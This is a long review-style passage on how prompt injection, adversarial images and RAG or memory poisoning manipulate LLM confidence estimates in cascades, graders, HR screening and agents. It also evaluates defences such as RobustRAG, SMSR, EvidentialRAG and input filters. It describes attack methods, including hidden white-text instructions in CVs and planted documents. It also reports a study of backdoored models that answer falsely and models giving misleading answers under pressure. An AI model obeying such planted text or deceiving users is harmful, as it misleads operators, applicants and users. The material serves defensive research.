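Unlike a cascade, a router chooses a model before any model has answered. According to *RerouteGuard* (2026), malicious queries can push a router towards a more expensive model, a weaker one or one with poorer safeguards. The crudest method, described in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), is a message telling the router to treat the query as easy. In a cascade, the attacker has to change the cheap model's confidence or mislead the program that judges its answer.

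### Pushing queries up to the strong model

A user who wants the best available answer has a reason to lower the cheap model's certainty, since the provider pays for the extra computing. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this manipulation on cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One cascade paired two Gemma 4 models (E2B and 26B), and another paired two Qwen3-VL models (2 and 32 billion parameters). The questions came from MMBench (general questions), ScienceQA (school science) and MMMU (university subjects).

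The researchers shrank each image slightly and put a patterned border around it, leaving the picture and the question intact. They needed the cheap model's output probabilities to design the border, but didn't need to know how the cascade measured confidence or what threshold it used. The table shows the cheap models' average confidence on MMMU.

| Measure of confidence | Gemma: clean → altered | Qwen: clean → altered |
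|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Average probability of each token in the response | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Overlap in wording among five responses | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

All three measures fell, so switching from one to another would not have protected the cascade. The first row is oddly low, though. If a model split its probability among ten options, the top one would still get at least 0.10, so the border probably disrupted the output more broadly than ordinary uncertainty would. An operator who checked for such low values might notice the attack.

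In most settings, the cascades passed nearly every altered query to the strong model, even when the threshold would normally pass on only a small share. At the prices in the example, this attack would raise the cost of a cascade designed to pass on 10% of queries from 3 units per query to about 21. Blurring the images hardly changed the routing, and a written request to question the first answer had a moderate effect.

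The answers improved because the strong model could still read the pictures. With a threshold meant to send 10% of queries to the strong model, the Gemma cascade's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% on MMBench (tested on only 117 questions), from 40% to 55% on MMMU and from 75% to 87% on ScienceQA. An operator who monitored only answer quality would therefore see an improvement, and would have to check the share of queries sent to the strong model, or the bill, to find the problem.

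Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of cleaning the images before the cheap model saw them. Reducing the number of colours had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only when the cascade normally passed on few queries. JPEG compression helped most but did not restore normal routing. With Qwen, a border designed on MMBench worked almost as well on the other two question sets. The researchers tested only cheap models that were small and open, used multiple-choice questions, and did not attack a commercial cascade.

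### Keeping hard queries with the cheap model

Raising the cheap model's confidence does the opposite kind of damage, because the strong model never sees the query. The number of errors this adds, compared with using the strong model for everything, is:

extra errors = share kept × (cheap model's error rate − strong model's error rate)

Both error rates refer to the queries that the cheap model keeps. Suppose it keeps the easiest 80% and gets 5% of them wrong, while the strong model would have got 3% wrong. The cascade then makes 1.6 more errors per 100 queries than the strong model alone. Now suppose inserted text makes the cheap model confident about the other 20% as well, so it keeps those too. It gets 60% of them wrong, while the strong model would have got 20% wrong. That adds another 8 errors per 100 queries, while the cost falls from 5 units per query to 1.

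Sun, Chen and Li (2026) carried out an attack of this kind in *When Efficiency Backfires*. In their cascades, a separate small language model judged whether the cheap model's answer was good enough, which is a common design. They added text to each query that misled the cheap model and led the judge to accept wrong answers. Their results therefore concern the judge's score, not the cheap model's own confidence. The table shows one two-model cascade.

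| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the cascade | 78% | 21% |
| Accuracy of the cheap model alone | 48% | 16% |
| Accuracy of the strong model alone | 76% | 63% |
| Judge's decisions that were right | 86.5% | 18% |
| Average cost per query | 10.4 | 9.3 |

Given the same altered text, the strong model alone would still have answered 63% of the queries correctly. The other 42 points of lost accuracy came from leaving queries with the cheap model. The cost also fell by about 10%, so there would be no rising bill to serve as a warning sign, as there was in the image attack.

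The attack was weaker but still effective on cascades of commercial models that Sun and colleagues could not inspect. Text designed on other cascades lowered their accuracy from 91–94% to 74–76% and cut their cost by 15–45%. When Sun and colleagues tried to raise costs instead, they did so by up to 149% on some cascades.

Filters gave partial protection. On a set of news headlines, the attack had cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, and three filters raised it to between 42% and 50%. The strictest filter setting stopped about four in five attacks but also interfered with 46% of ordinary queries.

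### Deciding whether to answer

A model can also apply a kind of threshold itself by declining to answer when it is unsure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence controls this choice. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, first without and then with the option to decline. When it had to choose, it answered 64% of the questions correctly. When it could decline, it declined 57%, answered 30% correctly and answered 13% incorrectly.

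Token-probability confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of whether GPT-4o would decline a question than the question's difficulty was. The model was about equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was 77%. This correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the choice, so the researchers also changed confidence directly in an open model, Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it was less confident. They then added the difference to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions. Without this change, Gemma declined to answer 28% of them. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence and 7% when they raised it.

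The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% with lowered confidence and 54% with raised confidence. The number of questions it answered changed much more. Per 100 questions, it gave about 20 correct and 14 wrong answers with lowered confidence, and about 50 correct and 43 wrong answers with raised confidence.

It is not certain exactly what the researchers changed, because they sorted questions by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of declining. The pattern they added may therefore partly push the model directly towards or away from declining. They estimate that two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between declining and the real answers. But the probability of declining largely determines whether the model declines, so this estimate is weaker support than it seems.

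The experiment altered Gemma's internal activity without changing its context. Inserted text also changes internal activity. Text that raises confidence could therefore plausibly lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline, and text that lowers confidence could lead it to withhold a correct answer. This would fit the earlier finding that unhelpful documents made Qwen-2.5-7B decline far more questions, though that study did not establish that lower confidence was the cause.

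As in Kumaran's study of commitment, stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities. Text that affects only a model's assessment of its own answer might therefore change whether the model gives that answer.

Operators can't fix this by writing a confidence threshold into the prompt, because models follow such instructions loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, it declined too often. At 80% confidence, it declined about half the time even when the threshold was 46%.

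### Certainty words in graded text

Developers also use models to grade answers, essays and job applications, and a text's expressions of certainty can change its grade.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, had five models mark answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. When the researchers added phrases like "I'm not sure, but" to correct answers written by GPT-4, the share that GPT-4o marked as correct fell from 93% to 74%, and the share for Llama-3-8B fell from 95% to 48%, even though such phrases don't affect whether an answer matches the reference. GPT-4-turbo's marks hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy of nine human judges (87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them). Phrases expressing certainty had much smaller effects and, if anything, slightly lowered the marks.

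Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar bias in a harder task. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately. The last two columns count papers that scored above the acceptance cut-off in only one version.

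| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hesitant version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

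Some of these differences are noise, particularly for Gemini, whose scores varied a lot when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. Gemma and Qwen changed few decisions because they scored nearly every paper far above the cut-off.

Most of the result looks like a penalty for hedging, though Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe it as a reward for confident rhetoric. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma clearly scored the confident versions above the originals. The hesitant versions were also much further from normal writing, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores.

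A paper that hedges may deserve a lower review score because it claims less. The researchers checked that the versions closely matched the originals in meaning, but the hesitant ones matched least well, so weaker claims may explain a small part of the penalty.

Hedging also lowers the scores that models give job applicants. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score interview answers that had the same content but were written in either a hedged or a confident style. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale, about 20% lower than the confident answers' 3.28. The models also recommended the hedging candidates less often.

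Grading with several models may not remove such a bias, because all six reviewers in the table leaned the same way. Some grading systems are themselves cascades that accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that three cheap judges repeated nearly all of the decision model Jev's most confident errors. Checking Jev's confident verdicts against another cheap judge would therefore catch few of these errors.

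### Instructions hidden in CVs

Some job applicants have tried to influence such grades with outright instructions. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025), who both work at the job site Indeed, reported finding CVs on the site with instructions for an AI system to rate the candidate highly. In every case they identified, the instructions were in tiny white text, which a recruiter would not see but a model would read.

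They then tested ten such texts of their own on five OpenAI models. Each model compared CVs with an employer's criteria and gave each criterion a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount. Across 24 ways of setting up the prompt, the success rates were:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
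| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% |

The prompt mattered as much as the model. With the best set-up for each model, two of the ten attacks succeeded on gpt-4.1-nano and none succeeded on the other models. In most set-ups without a warning about untrusted text, about half of the attacks succeeded.

The success rates don't show how much any one applicant gained, because a significant change in the labels could be large or small. The labels also measure how well a CV fits the job, not how sure the model is of its judgement. Akdemir and Levy's evidence from real CVs shows that applicants tried this, but not that it got anyone an interview.

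### How people respond to a displayed confidence

Many answers reach a person with some sign of how certain the model is. The person may use that sign to decide how carefully to check the answer, much as software uses a threshold. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of such signs in chatbots, summarises earlier experiments. In those done before chatbots became common, showing a certainty percentage could help people do a task better and trust a system when trust was warranted. In experiments with language models, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" also affected how much people relied on an answer, and small changes in phrasing had large effects.

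Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for each relation stated in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

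Showing uncertainty for each relation also led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI. Neither study tampered with the displayed confidence. But if people treat the display as a substitute for checking, an attacker who raises the model's confidence in a false answer also makes people less likely to check it.

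## Ways to protect a confidence estimate from untrusted text

A confidence estimate is safer to rely on if whoever wrote the text being judged can't influence the estimate. The most direct way to prevent that influence is to make the estimate without access to the text.

### Estimating confidence away from the text

Asking a model how confident it is in its answer while the documents are still in the context gives little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), researchers planted false passages in a searchable collection of building rules and had a model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Compared with the clean collection, the expected calibration error rose by 0.205, to 0.309, and the AUROC fell by 0.161, to 0.489, which is no better than guessing. A separate verifier model that read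 the same passages had an AUROC of only 0.21. It tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones because the planted passages supported them. Filtering the retrieved passages raised its AUROC only to 0.58.

A system can instead get one answer before the model reads any documents and one after, then compare them. One rule, a baseline in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), picks the answer with the higher token probability. This rule favours an attacker who can make the model certain. In *When Context Bites* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's answers had higher token probabilities with poisoned documents than with clean ones, and ten repeated answers agreed more closely. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) also found that uncertainty could fall when misleading text turned a right answer into a wrong one.

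Treating a large change in the answer as a warning can cause false alarms, because a true report of last night's match also changes it. The model's answer without documents may also be a poor reference. On the test set in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), models without documents were right about as often as they were wrong. Always following the documents was no safer. With clean documents, Qwen3.5-35B's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 71 percentage points, but when the documents led to the wrong person or thing, wrong answers were ahead by 67 points. The paper's method, which weighs the two sources with a prior instead of always preferring one, did slightly worse on clean documents, where right answers led by 64 points, and much better on misleading ones, where they led by 18.

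Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, made the comparison one document at a time. Their filter answers the question with all the retrieved documents, then again with each one left out, and scores each document:

score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × (fall in uncertainty when the document is removed)

If uncertainty rises instead, the second term is zero. The filter drops the document with the highest score before the final answer. Filtering five documents takes six model calls instead of one. On factual questions with 10% of the documents poisoned, the filter cut the attack success rate to zero, but the attacks succeeded only 7% to 10% of the time without it.

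Two planted documents that agree would probably defeat Kumar and colleagues' score, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the answer doesn't change. They acknowledge this weakness but have not yet measured it. The score's uncertainty term is also meant to detect documents that confuse the model, but *When Context Bites* found that poisoned documents make the model more certain. Those documents can be detected only by how much the answer changes when they are removed, and removing a good page changes it just as much if no other page contains the answer. In *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026), a similar score ranked the poisoned document as the most influential in 86% of cases, but a document can also be influential because it is correct.

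### Rating a finished answer in a fresh context

The system can also rate a finished answer without the documents in context. It opens a new context that contains only the question and the answer, and asks the same model how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes one short extra call.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used this procedure for a different purpose in *Confidently Deceptive*, which studied answers that mislead the user, either because the system prompt requested a false answer or because the scenario pressured the model to give one. Models tended to rate such answers as unlikely to be true. The researchers wanted to know whether the context that had produced the answers also caused the low ratings, so they removed it.

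Misleading answers received fairly low ratings in a fresh context. Where no prompt had requested a falsehood, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash gave them average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. Where a prompt had requested one, removing it usually raised the ratings on two of the three question sets, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. None of these tests involved planted documents or an attacker trying to raise the rating, so they support rating answers in a fresh context but don't show that it stops injection.

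The method works only if the model can recognise a false answer on its own. Models may often be unable to do this, since those in Kim and Kang's tests barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A true answer about recent news might also get a low rating. Asad and colleagues tested models with a backdoor that made them answer falsely, and two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. They gave those ratings in the original context, but a fresh context would not undo the training.

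A long answer can also carry the attacker's arguments into the new context, so passing on only the short conclusion is safer. A fresh context doesn't help with tasks like sorting an article by topic, because judging the label requires reading the article.

### Answering from each document separately

Suppose a search returns five documents, and the model answers from each one in a separate context and takes the majority answer. Four of the answers are A and one is B. If an attacker replaces one of the A documents with one that supports B, A still wins 3 to 2. One planted document can flip the result only if the vote was already 3 to 2, but three can decide it whatever the other two documents contain.

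The share of votes for the winning answer can also serve as a confidence estimate. With five documents, one planted document can move an answer's share by at most 20 points, even if it claims to be certain. Repeated runs on the same context offer no such limit. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes would give a document that claims certainty more influence. If four untampered documents each lead to probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a planted one leads to 1.0 for B, then B wins by a total of 2.6 to 2.4, although A would have won the vote 4 to 1.

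Voting relies on the documents' errors being independent. If each of five independent documents has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If three of the five copy one source, that source determines the majority, which is then wrong 20% of the time. An attacker can also make copies look independent. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) spreads one false claim over five documents, each with a different role in supporting it.

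*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the main method with a guarantee. It splits the retrieved passages into groups and gets an answer from each group. In one version, a program then counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the model only the common keywords to write the final reply. Another version combines the groups' token probabilities at each step, and no group can contribute more than 1 to any token.

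RobustRAG's guarantee applies up to a set number of malicious passages, whatever they say and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. For each question, a calculation finds the worst answer that those passages could cause. The main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval, and could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. It reduced the success rates of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The guarantee covers the answer, not any confidence number attached to it, and is possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones.

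Separate answers also work badly when a question needs facts from several pages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) adapted the keyword version to Llama-3-8B with five retrieved passages, one of them planted. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search questions, the defence cut the endorsement rate from 42% to 20%. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts, the rate was about the same as with no defence. With five planted passages, replies endorsed the attacker's answer 57% of the time on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA.

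*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines answers from many subsets of the passages and proves a limit on how far malicious passages can shift the meaning of the combined answer. With 20% of passages poisoned, the attack success rate on one question set was 1% and accuracy was 68%. The limit doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since even a small shift in meaning, such as one changed digit, can make an answer wrong.

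### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

A 3 to 2 vote among documents doesn't show how strongly each one supports its answer, and model responses often don't mention that there is a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a document that contradicted what the model had learned in training, but only about a third of responses mentioned the contradiction. For three models, it appeared more often in their reasoning than in their responses to the user.

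Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, calculate the conflict outside the model that writes the answer. A small model reads each passage, extracts the answer it supports and gives that answer an evidence score e. If there are M possible answers, and S is M plus all of the passage's evidence scores, then:

belief in an answer = e ÷ S

uncertainty = M ÷ S

An irrelevant passage scores near zero for every answer, so almost all of its weight goes to uncertainty.

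Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. One passage supports A with a score of 8, which gives a belief of 0.8 in A and an uncertainty of 0.2. A second passage supports B just as strongly, so the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster–Shafer theory's classical combination rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 44% to each answer and only 11% to uncertainty. EvidentialRAG instead moves 60% of the conflict into uncertainty, so uncertainty is 42% and each answer gets 29%.

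The system answers directly if uncertainty is below 35%, describes the disagreement if uncertainty is between 35% and 65%, and declines to give a definite answer above 65%. In the example, it would report that the sources disagree.

Now an attacker adds a third passage that repeats B. By the published formulas, uncertainty falls to 22%, belief in B rises to 71%, and the system answers B without mentioning a conflict. The order of the passages also matters. If the passage supporting A comes last instead of first, uncertainty is 47% and the system reports the conflict. An attacker who can influence the ranking might therefore benefit from ranking their passage lower.

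Hossain and colleagues tested the system on CRAG, a retrieval benchmark, using questions for which the retrieved text was ambiguous or contradictory. Corrective RAG, the strongest of the systems they compared, checks the text it retrieves and takes corrective steps if the quality seems poor.

| System | Replies with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts explained | ECE | Answers declined | Time per question |
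|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 0.245 | 5.2% | 1.2 s |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 0.154 | 25.1% | 3.5 s |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 | 39.2% | 2.1 s |

On two other tests, it made fewer unsupported claims when documents contradicted the model's training, and it did about as well as Corrective RAG on multi-step questions with no conflict. Raising both thresholds made the system decline less often (28% instead of 39%). The additional direct answers should have produced more unsupported claims, but the rate fell from 34.8% to 32.1%.

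The tests used naturally unreliable or benchmark documents, not pages planted to defeat the system. The method treats every passage as equally reliable, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the small model may behave differently with adversarial documents. Like NOVA's training, it can't help when the only passage on a subject is false.

### Controlling what enters and leaves memory

An agent's memory can be protected when the agent saves an entry and again when it reads the entry back. In both cases, it helps if software records the entry's origin separately, since summaries tend to omit it.

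A trust score goes further and estimates how much to trust each entry. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested one on their hospital-records agent. A guard model checked whether the agent's output was safe and relevant. Other checks compared the answer with the known correct one and looked for phrases typical of the attack. Together, the checks produced a score from 0 to 1. The system stored only entries with high scores and lowered the scores as entries aged. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

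With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed safe but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. Because the other 28 had the same score, no threshold could have separated them from the poisoned entries, and a filter at reading time with a cut-off of 0.5 would have removed nothing. The guard that assigns these scores reads text that the attacker has influenced, so its trust score is another confidence estimate that needs protection.

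Expiring old entries limits how long a false one can do harm, but it also removes old facts that are still true and favors newly planted entries. Dates are a good guide only if the attacker can't write them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that preferred newer documents, using correct dates. The rule cut the number of correct answers spoiled by outdated documents from 16 of 66 to zero for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to zero for Claude. A related ranking method given incorrect dates never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

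Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a memory defence with a guarantee. In the first part of the defence, the server signs each legitimate entry with a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the agent ignores unsigned entries. This cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. However, a signature shows only that an entry came through the normal route, and the server also signs false claims that an agent reads and saves.

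The second part deals with signed entries. For each question, the system finds the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random and gets an answer, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 entries is malicious, a draw misses it 75% of the time. The attacker needs the entry to appear in at least three of the five draws:

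10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is the guaranteed limit, which assumes that every answer based on the malicious entry is malicious. The table compares the limit with results on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, each repeated 30 times.

| Malicious signed entries | Entries to draw from | Guaranteed limit | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
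| 2 | 20 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The 10.4% limit therefore applies to one malicious entry among 20, when each of five answers uses a draw of five entries. It limits how often the attacker's answer wins, but does not measure whether the winning answer is true or how confident the agent is in it. In *MemoryDojo*, false entries often produced copies, and a second malicious entry would raise the limit to 40%. Keeping the limit near 10% takes about 19 clean entries for each malicious one.

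The proof also assumes that the attacker needs a majority, but with three labels the answers can split 2–2–1, and a tie could go to the attacker. When Sharma reworded the planted entries, attack success was one to two points above the limit in all three small-memory tests, though each excess was within sampling error. The judge is another weak point, because the test questions had known right and malicious answers, which a working system would lack.

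In a more realistic test, an attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent itself saved the false claims. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. It makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. A method without a guarantee, which ignores memory whenever it changes the answer, let through 3.8% of attacks in the same 20-entry setting where SMSR let through 8.0%. But it probably did so largely by not answering the question, since no model can correctly state a fictional company's rules without its memory.

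### Separating instructions from data and filtering input

Developers can also try to stop injected text from working at all, for example by training models to follow instructions only from authorised parts of the context. The SEP benchmark tests this by giving a model a trusted instruction and some data containing a second instruction. Each second instruction is tied to a particular word, and if that word appears in the reply, the model has obeyed the instruction. *SecOPD* (2026) uses SEP both with fixed attacks and with an attacking model that learns from the target's replies.

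Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes results and revises the text, succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the best attack of each kind against several defences on a small Qwen model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against three defences that had done well against fixed attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which adaptive attackers beat eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time, and twelve defences against jailbreaks more than 90% of the time.

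*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before sending it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This works for a secret because the program can be given the exact text to block, but to catch a false answer it would need the correct one.

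Input filters remove suspicious text before the model reads it. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes passages that seem irrelevant to the question, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of how it works. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones, and the filter added little delay. However, the test did not cover a persistent attacker, who would keep revising the attack.

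Filters that look for commands can miss malicious text and remove harmless text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of each. Its filter left in a false request to transfer money because the user had asked the model to pay a bill and the request looked like part of the bill. It also removed cooking steps from a recipe, apparently because they were phrased as orders.

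A filter that looks for commands won't catch a false factual claim, because the claim contains none. The statement that editors filed a sports article under world news has the same grammatical form as a true statement, and it is highly relevant to the question, so a relevance filter has no basis for removing it either. To reject it, a filter would have to know the article's real topic, which is what the model is being asked to determine. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an open command to ignore earlier instructions and give a certain answer worked less often than the plain false note on four of five systems, so on those four a command filter would have targeted the less effective text.

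Some benchmarks deliberately exclude false claims. The review process in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) requires each test attack to contain a working instruction and screens out attacks that also invent or change facts needed for the user's task. A filter's score on that benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well it detects false claims.

Telling the model to be careful is easy but can make matters worse. When Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence, replies endorsing the planted answer rose from 35 to 61 in 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, rewriting prompts before the model read them disturbed its confidence ratings more than the attack did.

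### Testing at the alarm rate in use

An operator who relies on a confidence threshold should test it at the alarm rate that reviewers can handle. After setting the threshold on clean cases, the operator inserts false text into other cases and counts the hijacked answers that pass. One version of the inserted text should claim certainty, because such text got nearly every hijack past the threshold in tests by Yao and colleagues.

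The missed share can mislead if a defence also changes the number of hijacks. Yao and colleagues therefore report a second figure:

unflagged share = share of attacks that hijack the answer × missed share

Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the threshold misses 400 of those, or 67%. A new filter then reduces the successful attacks to 100, of which the threshold misses 95, or 95%. The threshold now misses a larger share of successful attacks, but the system is much safer because the share of all attacks that succeed without being flagged has fallen from 40% to 9.5%.

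A defence can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong recommend running every question four times, with and without planted text, each with and without the defence, and counting both the attacks the defence prevents and the ones it introduces. Simple text matching isn't enough to count these accurately. On HotpotQA, a defence called TrustRAG appeared from text matching to prevent 20 attacks and introduce 20. When the researchers read the replies, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the reply mentioned the attacker's answer while doubting or rejecting it. For a confidence threshold, the same four runs should also record each answer's confidence and how many clean cases go to review.

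The amount of planted text matters as much as its wording. Dahal and Xiong set a detector based on retrieval scores to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. It caught 59 of 60 replies containing the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five. A small test can also make a defence look better than it is. If a threshold misses none of 60 hijacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.
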